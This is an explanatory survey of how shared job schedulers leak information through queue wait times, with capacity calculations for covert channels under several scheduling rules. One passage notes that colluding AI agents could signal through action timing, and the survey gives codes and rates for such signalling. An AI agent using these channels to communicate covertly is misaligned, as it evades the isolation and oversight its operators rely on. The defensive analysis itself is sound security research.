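# Job-queue wait times and scheduler decisions as timing channels

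## How shared schedulers let one user's activity show in another's waiting

A scheduler is a program that decides which waiting job runs next on a shared computer system, and on which machine. Universities use schedulers to divide a supercomputer among research groups, and companies use them to spread work over rented servers. There is rarely enough hardware to run every job at once, so jobs queue, and one user's job can delay another's. Anyone who measures that delay learns a little about what the other users are doing. Two users who are forbidden to communicate can also send coded messages by deliberately delaying each other's jobs and measuring the delays.

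Computer scientists have studied both possibilities since the early 1970s, first for programs that took turns on a single processor and later for networks and cloud services. They usually call the signal a timing channel because it travels in the timing of events. The parties are tenants, meaning users, teams or software agents that share a system but that the operator means to keep isolated from one another. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) models all such systems the same way. Several users send jobs to one processor, which works on one job at a time, and the delay of each user's jobs depends on the number, timing and size of everyone else's.

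### The path of a job

To run a simulation, a researcher submits a job, which is the program plus a request for resources, such as four processors for an hour. The system records the time, then decides on admission by checking who she is and whether the request fits her limits. An admitted job joins the queue, which the scheduler puts in order. The simplest ordering rule is first come, first served (FCFS); other rules favour urgent work, or tenants who have used little of the system lately. When the job's turn comes, the scheduler decides its placement, meaning which machine will run it, and that machine loads and starts the program.

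Large installations handle these steps with an orchestrator, a system that accepts, places, starts and restarts jobs across many machines. Its shared management services are called the control plane, as distinct from the machines that run the jobs. In Kubernetes, a common orchestrator, every request passes through one front-end server, and a scheduler watches for unassigned jobs and assigns each to a machine based on resource limits and rules about which jobs should run together or apart, as *Exploiting and Securing Docker containers and Kubernetes pods from a MitM attack* (2026) describes.

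A tenant sees only parts of this process, but some of them depend on other users' jobs. One is queue depth, the number of jobs waiting at a given moment. Some systems show it to any user who asks. On others, a tenant can still estimate it from her own wait time (the time from submission to start), because under FCFS a new job waits for everything ahead of it. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (2014) treats each job an attacker submits as a sample of the queue's length.

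Dispatch latency is the part of a job's wait between when it could run and when it starts. A busy control plane can lengthen it even when machines are free. Placement also carries information. If a small job that usually runs on one machine is sent to another, something else has probably filled the usual one.

### One bit from one machine

If two tenants share a machine that runs one-minute jobs in first-come, first-served (FCFS) order, one can use the queue to send the other the answer to a yes-or-no question. At noon, the sender submits a job for "yes" or stays idle for "no". An instant later, the receiver submits a probe job, whose only purpose is to reveal when it starts. The probe starts at noon if the sender stayed idle and at 12:01 if the sender submitted a job. The receiver reads the start time from its own job record and learns the answer, which is one bit of information if "yes"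 and "no" were equally likely.

By 12:02 the machine is free again in either case and the pair can send another bit, so they can send thirty bits an hour. That is slow, but it is enough to leak a short secret. Millen (1999), in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, suggests that the most valuable information on a system is probably a 512-bit encryption key. Sending that key at this rate would take about seventeen hours.

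Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe the same scheme with processor time in place of queued jobs. A program with access to secrets sends a one by demanding so much processor time that a program without access finds the machine busy, and a zero by leaving the machine idle.

In real queues, other tenants add noise. If a third tenant submits a job at noon, the probe starts late even though the sender stayed idle, and the receiver records a wrong answer. Spare capacity weakens the signal more, because when a second machine is free, the probe starts at noon whatever the sender does. Proctor and Neumann note that this kind of channel works by exhausting the resource, so a system whose heaviest load never uses up the processor time does not have one. They also point out that an operator with that much hardware gains nothing from sharing it on demand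 and might as well give every user a fixed portion.

### Side, covert, timing and storage channels

The example is a covert channel, a path not meant for communication that a sender and a receiver use deliberately. The probe would start late behind anyone's job, though, so the delay can also act as a side channel, a path by which one party learns about another's activity without the other's cooperation.

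Kadloor and colleagues had earlier demonstrated a side channel on home internet connections. An attacker sent evenly spaced test packets to a victim's DSL router and timed the replies. The router handled packets in order of arrival, as an FCFS scheduler handles jobs, and the reply times clearly tracked the traffic entering the victim's computer.

Side channels and covert channels differ in intent but often share a mechanism. Ullrich, Zseby and colleagues (2015), in *Network-Based Secret Communication in Clouds*, collected twenty published side channels in cloud systems and judged that eighteen could also serve as covert channels if someone deliberately manipulated what leaked. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) derives both kinds of channel from a single delay, which arises when two graphics processors compete for their host computer's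 memory. A cooperating sender encodes bits by switching the receiver's read times between high and low. An attacker with no partner measures how long the slowdown lasts to infer the length of a language model's answer or whether the model refused.

A job queue can serve as both a storage channel and a timing channel. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) defines a storage channel as one in which the sender alters a data item and the receiver detects the altered value. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes the receiver, and the receiver interprets the delay. If a status command prints the number of waiting jobs, the sender can raise that number and the receiver can read it, which makes a storage channel. The name of the machine a job was assigned to can also be used as a storage channel. If the operator hides the number of waiting jobs, the receiver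 can submit a probe job and infer the load from how long it takes, which makes a timing channel.

In the US government handbook *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) keeps the distinction between storage and timing channels for consistency with the official criteria, but holds that nothing fundamental separates them in theory. The difference still matters in practice to someone who runs a scheduler, because removing a column from a status page is much easier than removing the waiting.

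### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea that load can leak information goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which he imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Existing protections could stop the program from reading files it wasn't authorized to read. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that a leak, unlike wrong results, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

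Lampson's note lists ways a program could leak data to its owner, starting with obvious ones. The program could remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data into the owner's files, or send the owner a message. It could also encode a few bits in the bill. Finally, it could vary its ratio of computing to input and output, and another program running at the same time could observe the effect on the system's performance. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for paths like this last one, which nobody intended for information transfer at all. Later authors, including Kemmerer, extended the term to storage channels.

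Total isolation, in which a confined program makes no calls on any other program, would be enough to prevent such leaks. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since it rules out calls to the operating system, and even time-slicing can cause trouble. He proposes instead that the customer determine everything the program sends through such channels, and that the operating system enforce this by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk accesses where necessary. On a job queue, a confined program would then have to submit work in a pattern that does not depend on the data it handles.

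Lampson warned that enforcement might take substantial resources and suggested a less demanding alternative, tolerating some leakage but limiting its rate. In a more pessimistic 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued that operators could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the channel through system load seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

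### Why permissions and encryption leave the channel open

Access control approves or refuses particular actions, such as reading a file. Signalling through a queue requires only permitted actions, since the sender and receiver each submit their own jobs and the receiver measures how long its jobs wait.

T. H. Van Vleck, who worked on the early time-sharing system Multics, recalls in a note on the Multicians website that in about 1976 he told a colleague timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later the colleague, Bob Mullen, showed him two processes on a large MIT installation under average load. Whatever Mullen typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The sender read or did not read certain pages of a public library file, and the receiver timed its own reads to determine whether those pages were already in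 memory. Neither man computed the rate, but Van Vleck puts it at teletype speed. He concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel.

Proving that a system follows its access rules does not rule out these channels either. Millen had just finished a mathematical proof that an experimental secure kernel, the core of an operating system, satisfied its access-control model. The kernel's designer then explained how a high-security process could signal to a low-security one by using up the disk quota. The proof was still correct, but access-control models of that kind did not cover such channels, whether the sender filled a disk quota or a whole machine.

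Encryption hides the contents of a message or job, but as Kadloor and colleagues point out, it does not alter the volume and timing of traffic. The receiver in the one-machine example never looks inside the sender's job anyway.

Separate accounts and permissions don't stop one tenant's activity from affecting another's wait, because the tenants still use the same machines. Gligor classes channels through shared processors, buses and memory as fundamental, meaning that they appear under any specification of the security software as long as the sharing continues. Proctor and Neumann trace the cause more exactly to allocation according to current need. If every group gets a fixed portion of processor time and can never borrow more, one group's load has no effect on another's delay. However, the processor may then sit idle during one group's time while another group's jobs wait.

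Most operators want a work-conserving scheduler, which never idles while a job is waiting. Kadloor and Kiyavash (2013), in *Exploiting Timing Side Channel in Secure Cloud Scheduling*, show that with two users, no such scheduler can give maximum privacy.

### Entropy and capacity

How much a leak matters depends partly on its rate, and the unit for that rate comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon measured information by the number of possible messages from which one is selected, regardless of their meaning. Entropy is the average amount of information gained by learning an outcome, or equivalently the uncertainty beforehand. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero because tossing it reveals nothing. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits because its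 result is easier to guess and therefore less informative on average.

In a job queue, the uncertain event is whether the other tenant submitted a job this minute. If that tenant always submits one every minute, the event has no entropy, and the receiver learns nothing from a probe, however long the probe waits.

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype with 32 symbols. Picking one of 32 takes five yes-or-no choices, so each symbol carries five bits. A machine that can transmit *n* symbols a second therefore has a capacity of 5*n* bits a second, even when it is used more slowly.

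Noise lowers capacity, usually without bringing it to zero. Suppose other tenants' jobs make the probe wrong one time in four, at random. The receiver's remaining uncertainty about each bit then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so each probe delivers about 0.19 bits. Proctor and Neumann work through a channel with this error rate that passes one raw bit roughly every seventeen minutes. A user who repeatedly collects the same answer needs about eighteen transmissions, or around five hours, to be 99 percent confident of it. Over a long message, a more efficient code could approach one bit for about every five transmissions. Lampson had already pointed out that suitable encoding gets the data through reliably however small the effect on the system, provided it is not zero.

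The covert channel's capacity also limits how fast the side channel can leak information. A cooperating sender can choose the load pattern the receiver can read best, so an unwitting victim observed by the same receiver cannot leak faster than that sender can transmit.

Kemmerer advises estimating the channel's rate and then deciding whether to block the channel, add noise or ignore it. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a control from the US government's catalogue of security controls that also involves estimating the maximum rate, although none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes it. Proctor and Neumann object to this approach. They argue that what matters for most installations is whether a secret gets out, and that a low rate only delays the leak.

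### Who could use the channel, and what they need

Kemmerer lists minimum conditions for a timing channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource and to a time reference, the sender must be able to change the receiver's response time, and something must start the exchange and keep its steps in order. In a job queue, this means the sender must be able to affect the load, the receiver must be able to observe delay, and both need a clock. Deliberate signalling also requires an agreed code.

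It is hard to deny users most of what they need for a timing channel. Anyone who can submit jobs can affect the load, and can also observe delays by seeing when their own jobs finish. Lipner considered letting each program see only a virtual time that depends on its own activity. According to the Purdue University slides, it was unclear whether this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the system. They can measure delays of seconds or minutes with a wristwatch.

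A curious tenant needs only permission to submit small jobs and a record of their delays, which vary with the victim's activity. Kadloor and colleagues assume a stronger attacker who also knows the scheduling policy and the victim's average submission rate, so that a scheduler that protects the victim from this attacker will also do well against attackers who know less. The attacker can learn when a rival team runs jobs, and perhaps how large they are, but never directly learns their contents.

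A compromised job is a program that runs with a legitimate user's permissions and carries hidden instructions from somebody else. It can read secrets but has no permitted way to send them out, so it must signal by varying the load while a partner elsewhere submits probes and decodes the result. Someone has to plant the program first, and it has to run at the same time as its partner. Millen concedes that such channels are difficult to exploit, but reports that when the question arose of whether any malicious party had tried, Bob Morris told a workshop "Yes". Millen gives no example, so this is little more than testimony.

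Two cooperating agents, whether people's programs or AI systems, already have their own accounts and jobs, so they need to add only the code and a common starting time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes the timing of actions among the signals that colluding AI agents could use. Kemmerer's test for whether a channel matters also applies to these agents. They must belong to separate protection domains and have no permission to communicate directly, since agents that are allowed to message each other don't need a queue to communicate.

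## How much information a first-come-first-served queue can carry

The sender and receiver in the one-machine example managed thirty bits an hour, but they wasted time letting the queue empty after every bit. To find the highest rate any pair could reach, researchers use a simplified queue. They divide time into equal slots and assume that every job takes exactly one slot, that the machine runs jobs in order of arrival, and that each user submits at most one job per slot. The load is the average number of jobs all users together submit per slot. It has to stay below 1, or the queue grows without limit.

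### Counting other people's jobs

In this model, a job that arrives at an empty queue runs immediately and departs at the start of the next slot. Suppose that probe job number *i* arrives in slot Aᵢ and departs in slot Dᵢ. It spent one slot running, and every other slot between those two times went to a job ahead of it. The queue depth when it arrived was therefore

q = Dᵢ − Aᵢ − 1.

The receiver can also count the jobs that arrived between two of its probes. Under FCFS, the machine runs those jobs after the first probe and before the second. If it never idles in that time, it spends every slot between the two departures on them, apart from the last slot, which goes to the second probe. The number of other jobs is

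Y = Dᵢ₊₁ − Dᵢ − 1.

Say the probes arrive in slots 10 and 12 and depart in slots 12 and 15. The first was in the system for two slots, so one job was ahead of it. The gap between the departures is three slots, so two other jobs came between the probes. The machine ran the old job in slot 10, the first probe in slot 11, the two new jobs in slots 12 and 13, and the second probe in slot 14. (If a probe and another job arrive in the same slot, the model puts the probe first.)

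The counting formula fails if the queue runs empty, because it counts idle slots as jobs. Suppose a probe arrives at an empty queue in slot 10 and departs in slot 11, and the next arrives in slot 15 and departs in slot 16. The formula gives four other jobs, but there may have been none. The receiver avoids this error if each probe arrives no later than the previous one departs. *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers* (Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2017) gives the same condition as a minimum queue depth of Aᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ − 1 when the first probe arrives. Since each probe also reveals the queue depth, the receiver can tell when the queue is getting too short and add jobs of its own.

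The test is simpler when there is only one other user. Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam (2013), in *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers*, prove that the count is then exact whenever a job is ahead of the second probe, because a single user who submits at most one job per slot can't rebuild a queue that has emptied. Two or more users can rebuild it, so a waiting job no longer proves that the machine was working the whole time.

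### Reading an unwitting user with tiny probes

An attacker can also use the same formulas for a side channel. Kadloor and colleagues prove that under FCFS the attacker can count another user's jobs exactly if it can submit very small probes very often. Their model drops the time slots, and the user's jobs, each one unit long, arrive at random times. They measure privacy by the attacker's mean squared error in estimating how many jobs the user submitted in each period. This error is zero for the best attacker under FCFS, and it equals the average number of jobs per period for an attacker who never probes and always guesses that average.

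The proof depends on probing more than once per job length. Suppose the user's jobs take one minute each and the attacker submits a probe every thirty seconds, with each probe running for a fraction of a second. A job that arrives between two probes can't finish before the second probe arrives, so it always delays that probe.

How the attacker counts the user's jobs depends on whether the previous probe has finished when the new one arrives. If it has finished and the new probe starts at once, the user submitted nothing between the two probes. If it has finished but the new probe has to wait, the first of the user's new jobs has been running for less than thirty seconds. The wait is therefore less than thirty seconds short of a whole number of minutes, and the attacker can round it up, so a wait of 40 seconds means one job and a wait of 100 seconds means two. If the previous probe is still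 in the system, the machine doesn't idle between the two probes, so the time between their departures, minus the second probe's running time, is exactly one minute for each job the user submitted between them.

The proof holds even if the attacker's total load is close to zero, because the attacker can make its probes shorter without sending them less often. A cap on each tenant's share of the processor would not stop the attack. Irregular job lengths would not stop it either, but the attacker would then learn the amount of work the user submitted instead of the number of jobs. Kadloor and colleagues show that the error in that case is at most the square of the time between probes, so the attacker can bring it as close to zero as it likes by probing more often.

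### When probes must be as large as ordinary jobs

Many systems don't accept arbitrarily small jobs, or spend a fixed minimum time on each. Gong and Kiyavash therefore returned to equal-sized jobs in *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers*. Their attacker wants to know exactly which slots the user submitted jobs in, and each probe takes a full slot. If the user's load is λ, the attacker can probe in at most a fraction 1 − λ of the slots without overloading the machine.

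At a load of one half, the attacker can probe every second slot and count the user's jobs in each pair of slots. If the count is zero or two, the attacker knows what happened in both slots, but if it is one, the attacker can't tell which slot the job came in. For a user who submits in each slot with probability one half, a count of one occurs half the time and leaves one bit unknown. Each pair holds two bits, so the attacker learns 1.5 of them on average, or 75 percent.

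In general, when 1/(1 − λ) is a whole number *n*, the leak per slot is 1 − λ times the entropy of the number of jobs in *n* slots. For other loads, the attacker alternates between the two nearest gaps and the formula averages over them. It gives these values:

| User's load | Information in the user's arrivals, bits per slot | Leaked, bits per slot | Share leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 96% |
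| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.44 | 54% |

As the user's load approaches zero, the leaked share approaches 100 percent, because the attacker can probe in nearly every slot. Light users therefore have the least protection, although there is less to learn about them. The number of bits leaked peaks at about 0.78 per slot, when the user's load is near 39 percent.

At higher loads, the attacker loses only the position of jobs within a short group of slots. Gong and colleagues also consider the easier goal of counting the user's jobs in each period. They find that FCFS again leaves no privacy, as long as each period lasts at least about 1/(1 − λ) slots. For a user who fills three quarters of the machine, that is four slots. With one-minute jobs, the attacker would know how many the user submitted in every four-minute period, which is enough to work out when a rival team is busy.

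However, this attacker is easy to notice. To reach these figures, it has to use nearly all the capacity the user leaves free, so the queue is always close to overload and the user's own jobs wait much longer than usual.

### The most a cooperating sender can send

A cooperating sender can avoid ambiguity about which slot a job came in by agreeing with the receiver to use only the job counts. Ghassami and Kiyavash calculated that the resulting covert channel has a capacity of 0.8114 bits per slot.

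The sender encodes one bit per slot by either submitting a job or staying idle. To read each slot separately, the receiver has to submit a probe in every slot, and the probes alone fill the machine. If the sender also submits in half the slots, the total load is 1.5. A message of 100 bits then takes about 150 slots to get through, so the real rate is two thirds of a bit per slot. The queue also keeps growing, and a real system would eventually start rejecting jobs.

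The receiver does better by probing every other slot, which leaves half the machine for the sender. In each pair of slots, the sender submits zero, one or two jobs, and the receiver counts them. If the three counts are equally likely, each pair carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, or about 0.79 bits per slot, which is within 3 percent of the capacity.

Mixing the two probing rates adds the last few percent of capacity. In the optimal scheme, the receiver probes every slot for about 18 percent of the time and every other slot for the rest. The sender makes room for the extra probes by submitting slightly less often. Overall, the sender's jobs fill about 41 percent of the slots and the probes the other 59 percent.

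Ghassami and Kiyavash find this mixture by solving

C = max [α h₁(g₁) + (1 − α) h₂(g₂)], subject to α(g₁ + 1) + (1 − α)(g₂ + ½) = 1.

Here α is the share of time in which the receiver probes every slot, and g₁ and g₂ are the sender's loads at the faster and slower probing rates. The function hₖ(g) is the highest entropy per slot that a count between 0 and *k* can have when its average is *kg*. The constraint sets the sum of the sender's and receiver's loads to 1, a limit the pair can approach but not exceed. The formula includes only gaps of one and two slots because the paper proves that the pair can replace any longer gaps with a mixture of these two without loss. The result is therefore the capacity over all possible codes in this model.

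If each slot lasts a minute, 0.8114 bits per slot comes to about 49 bits an hour. At that rate, the 512-bit key from the one-machine example would take ten and a half hours to send instead of seventeen. Slot length affects the rate far more than the choice of code does. With one-hour jobs, the same key would take 26 days. With one-millisecond jobs, which are more like packets in a router than batch jobs, the pair could send about 800 bits a second.

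The capacity is also only slightly higher than the 0.78 bits per slot that an unwitting user can leak when their jobs arrive unpredictably and at the right load. The main difference is that a deliberate sender can transmit a key, whereas the unwitting user reveals only when jobs arrived.

### A third user's jobs act as noise

Both results so far assume that only the sender and receiver are using the machine. Ghassami and Kiyavash add a third user who submits a job in each slot with some fixed probability, independently of the other two. The receiver can still count the jobs between its probes, but it can't tell the third user's jobs from the sender's. When the probes are two slots apart, the count now ranges from zero to four. If the receiver counts one job, either the sender or the third user could have submitted it.

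In their formula for this case, the number of jobs the third user adds follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The third user's load also reduces the capacity available to the pair. If the third user fills 10 percent of the slots, the formula gives about 0.52 bits per slot, down from 0.81 without a third user. With one-minute jobs, that is about 31 bits an hour.

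Most of this drop comes from noise rather than lost capacity. If the receiver could recognise the third user's jobs and subtract them, the pair could still send about 0.77 bits per slot. A small amount of other people's traffic cuts the pair's rate by more than a third but doesn't close the channel.

This part of the theory is a little less solid than the two-user result because Ghassami and Kiyavash checked one inequality in the proof numerically instead of deriving it. Real users also tend to submit jobs in bursts, which a fixed probability per slot doesn't capture. A long burst could mask the signal for a while, and a quiet night could leave the pair with almost the full 0.81 bits.

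### If the receiver can see the sender's jobs finish

*Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) contains the best-known result on queues and information. In its model, the sender encodes a message in the times at which it submits jobs, and the receiver sees when those jobs depart, so it doesn't need probes. The server adds noise by taking a random time over each job, which makes the gaps between departures differ from the gaps between submissions. This model suits a cluster whose status page shows everyone's finishing times, while Ghassami and Kiyavash's model suits one where users see only their own.

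Anantharam and Verdú found that, for a given average running time, the capacity is lowest when running times follow an exponential distribution. In that case, knowing how long a job has already run doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The capacity is then 1/e nats per average running time. A nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so this is about 0.53 bits, or 32 bits an hour for jobs that average a minute.

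That is less than the 0.81 bits available to a receiver with probes, but only because the running times are random. With the fixed-length jobs of the slotted model, a receiver who could see the sender's jobs depart would get a full bit per slot, because each job would leave one slot after it arrived and no probes would take up capacity. The receiver therefore loses about a fifth of the rate when it has to infer the sender's activity from its own delays.

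The sender might also do better by watching each job finish before submitting the next. Anantharam and Verdú proved that this feedback doesn't help when running times are exponential, and suspected that it helps in all other cases. Sahasranand and Tchamkerten (2023), in *Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times*, have since proved that it helps whenever running times have a fixed upper limit. With feedback, the sender loses nothing by waiting for each job to leave before submitting another, so no queue forms and the sender can encode a message in the length of the pause before each job. Many clusters stop jobs that exceed a time limit, and users can normally see when their own jobs end, so 0.53 bits is probably too low for a system that displays everyone's finishing times.

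### Whether 0.8114 is a ceiling for a real cluster

The slotted model assumes that the receiver knows exactly how long every job takes and has a perfect clock, that the queue never runs empty, and that no one else submits jobs. Dropping any of these assumptions lowers the rate, so 0.8114 bits per slot is an upper limit for a real system that runs one job of fixed length at a time and accepts no smaller probes.

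Jobs of unequal length are hardest to count when there are many of them. If jobs take between 50 and 70 seconds, a delay of two minutes can only mean two jobs, but a delay of ten minutes could mean anything from nine to twelve. Frequent probing largely avoids this problem by keeping the counts small. Random running times don't close the channel in Anantharam and Verdú's model either. *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2000) shows that a receiver who sees departures can still get 1/e nats per average running time from any server whose statistics stay stable, using a decoder designed for exponential running times. Information still gets through at some rate even if the server deliberately adds delays. The paper's theorems don't cover a receiver who sees only its own waits.

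Clock error and variation in dispatch latency both need to be well under half a job length. Timestamps recorded to the nearest second are good enough for one-minute jobs but useless for one-millisecond jobs. A few seconds of variation in dispatch latency would rarely change a count of one-minute jobs, though the variation on working clusters may be much larger.

Other assumptions lower the rate, and without them it can rise above 0.8114. If the scheduler accepts the tiny probes that Kadloor and colleagues consider, the probes take up almost no capacity and the pair can approach one bit per slot. The sender can also choose how long its jobs run. If the receiver can distinguish ten lengths, each job carries up to 3.3 bits. So 49 bits an hour isn't a safe upper limit for a cluster that lets users submit jobs of any length.

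Assuming a single server can underestimate or overestimate how much information the queue can carry. When 60 machines share one queue and all are busy with one-minute jobs, the queue moves about once a second instead of once a minute, so there are more chances to signal. But probes wait only if the sender, the receiver and the other tenants together keep all 60 machines busy.

Extra machines have a different effect if the receiver can see departures. Sundaresan and Verdú (2006), in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels*, studied several servers with exponential running times. The capacity with *m* servers is at most *m* times the single-server capacity. With unlimited servers it is infinite, because the sender can submit batches of any size and no job has to wait. If the receiver relied on its own waiting times instead, the capacity with unlimited servers would be zero.

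Capacity also does not measure how easily the channel can be detected. A pair sending at 0.8114 bits per slot keeps the machine almost full, which an operator could hardly miss. Anumula, Yardi and Ravi (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations*, ask how many extra jobs can go undetected. In their model, a server's operator secretly runs extra jobs alongside those of a legitimate user. The user knows the normal load and sees one statistic for each busy period (the stretch between one idle moment and the next), either the number of jobs the machine ran or how long the period lasted.

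In both cases, the number of extra jobs the operator can hide grows only with the square root of the number of busy periods, so it can hide only ten times as many jobs over a hundred times as many periods. If the number of extra jobs grows any faster, the user will almost surely detect them eventually. These jobs carry no message, so the result doesn't give a rate in bits. It suggests, though, that a sender trying to stay hidden from someone who knows the normal load would have to submit jobs less and less often over time. On a real cluster the normal load keeps changing, which would make the sender harder to spot.

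## How round robin, priority and reserved time slots change the leak

Under FCFS, a probe waits behind every job that arrived before it, so its delay reveals the whole queue. Other ordering rules make the probe wait for different things, which changes what its delay reveals. Most of the results below use the same slotted model as before.

### Round robin

A round-robin scheduler keeps a separate queue for each user and takes one job from each in turn, skipping anyone with nothing waiting. With two users, a sender with a hundred waiting jobs delays the receiver's next job by one slot instead of a hundred. The receiver can no longer infer the queue depth from a single wait, but it can still tell whether the sender has a job waiting, which is enough to send one bit.

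In *A Covert Queueing Channel in Round Robin Schedulers*, Ghassami, Yekkehkhany and Kiyavash (2017) calculated how fast the sender can pass bits to the receiver. In their model, the scheduler alternates between the two users when both have a job waiting. The receiver always keeps at least one job in its queue. If the sender stays idle, the scheduler serves the receiver in two consecutive slots, which the receiver reads as a 0. If the sender submits a job, the receiver waits one slot while that job runs, which it reads as a 1. A 0 therefore takes one slot and a 1 takes two.

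The sender must also stay idle during the second slot of every 1 it sends. Otherwise its jobs pile up, and the scheduler is still running them when the sender means to be silent. In one of the paper's examples, a sender that ignores this rule tries to send 1101 and the receiver reads 111.

Because a 1 takes twice as long as a 0, the sender does best with a code that uses fewer 1s. If *p* is the share of 1s, the average symbol takes 1 + *p* slots. It carries at most h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The capacity is the highest ratio of bits to slots:

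C = max h(p)/(1 + p).

Equal numbers of 0s and 1s give 1/1.5, or about 0.667 bits per slot. Using slightly fewer 1s lowers the entropy a little but shortens the average time by a larger proportion. Setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives p = (1 − p)², so p = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382, and the capacity is about 0.6942 bits per slot.

With one-minute jobs, a cooperating pair of users can send about 42 bits an hour under round robin, compared with 49 under first-come, first-served (FCFS). A 512-bit key would take a little over twelve hours to send instead of ten and a half. Round robin protects users from each other's long queues, but it slows a cooperating pair by only about 14 percent.

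### Millen's golden ratio

The number 0.6942 is also the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, and counting the possible messages shows why. A message that fills *t* slots starts either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 slots for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. The number of possible messages is therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

As slots are added, the number of possible messages grows like the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The ratio between neighbouring numbers approaches the golden ratio, so each extra slot multiplies the number of messages by about 1.618, which adds about 0.6942 bits.

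Gligor's handbook presents this way of counting as a general method for covert channels and credits it to a 1989 paper by Millen. *Noise Effects Upon A Simple Timing Channel* (Moskowitz, 1990) describes the channel Millen studied, in which a reply takes one clock tick, or two if a high-security user is interfering. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) applies the result to a round-robin server with two queues and credits the capacity to Shannon and Millen. The 2017 paper therefore arrived at a number specialists had known for decades. It added a proof that the receiver does best by always keeping a job waiting, and practical codes that approach the capacity.

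If an innocent user shares the sender's queue, that user's jobs can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. Moskowitz and his co-authors also examined this case, and their formula gives a capacity of about 0.49 bits per slot when one 0 in ten is changed and about 0.18 when half are.

Jobs of variable length give the sender more options. Mantel and Sudbrock (2007) describe a round-robin processor on which each program can run for a fixed quantum of time or stop early. The sender uses the whole quantum to send a 1 and stops immediately to send a 0, and the receiver tells them apart by when its own next turn starts. They trace this channel to Huskamp (1978). A sender that could stop at several distinguishable points could send more than one bit per turn, so 0.6942 is a limit only when all jobs are the same length.

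### Watching an unwitting user under round robin

An attacker can watch an unwitting user in much the same way, by submitting a new job as soon as its previous one finishes. In Gong and Kiyavash's analysis, each of the attacker's jobs takes one slot if the user's queue is empty and two if it isn't. When the user submits a single job after a quiet spell, the attacker learns exactly when it arrived. If a second job follows closely, the attacker may know only that the second job arrived in one of two slots.

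Round robin gives light users almost no protection, because they rarely submit jobs close together. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* proves that the leaked share of a user's pattern approaches 100 percent as the user's load approaches zero. At a load of 10 percent, the attack reveals at least 95 percent of the pattern, compared with 96 percent under FCFS. The attack stops working at loads above 50 percent, because the attacker's jobs and the user's would together overload the machine. The paper does not establish how much round robin leaks for busier users.

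### Longest queue first

A longest-queue-first scheduler serves whichever user has more jobs waiting and always breaks ties in favour of the same user. It leaks the most of any rule discussed here, but it needs less storage for waiting jobs than FCFS or round robin and approximates a rule that network switches use to maximise throughput.

The attacker again keeps exactly one job in its queue. If ties go to the other user, a job from that user makes both queues length one, so the scheduler runs the user's job and the attacker waits. If the user submits nothing, the attacker's job runs at once. The attacker can therefore tell in each slot whether the user submitted a job. If ties go to the attacker instead, one of the user's jobs stays in the queue, and from then on every new arrival makes the user's queue longer than the attacker's and delays the attacker by a slot.

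Under priority scheduling, the attacker learns the user's complete arrival pattern at any load, whereas FCFS and round robin hide some of the detail when jobs arrive close together. A user who submits at random in half the slots leaks one bit per slot, so a deliberate sender could approach that rate, compared with 0.81 bits per slot under FCFS.

The attack may also be harder for its victim to notice. When the user wins ties, all the user's jobs start immediately, and the attacker's jobs use only the slots left over. An operator would see that the machine is never idle, but the user would experience no delays.

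### Reserved time slots

Time-division scheduling (TDMA) gives each tenant fixed slots in advance. With two tenants, one might get the odd slots and the other the even ones. If a tenant has no job ready, its slot stays empty. The start time of a probe then depends only on the timetable and the receiver's own earlier jobs, so the queue leaks nothing. Kadloor and colleagues prove that even an attacker who can freely choose the size and timing of its jobs does no better than if it had never probed.

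TDMA wastes capacity because one user's idle slots cannot go to another. FCFS limits only the users' combined load, but under TDMA with *m* equal users, each one must stay below 1/*m* of the machine. If ten research groups share a cluster this way, a group that needs 15 percent of it will keep falling further behind, even if the other nine submit nothing. Kadloor and colleagues call the policy optimal for privacy but impractical. The Multicians account reaches a similar conclusion about Multics, where closing the processor-demand channel would have required the scheduler to reserve slots for higher security levels and idle when they had no work, instead of passing the time to lower levels.

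Giving each tenant a fixed amount of time does not prevent leaks if the scheduler can still change when the tenant runs. *TimeDice* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues) shows that real-time applications can pass information between groups of programs even when the system strictly enforces each group's time allotment.

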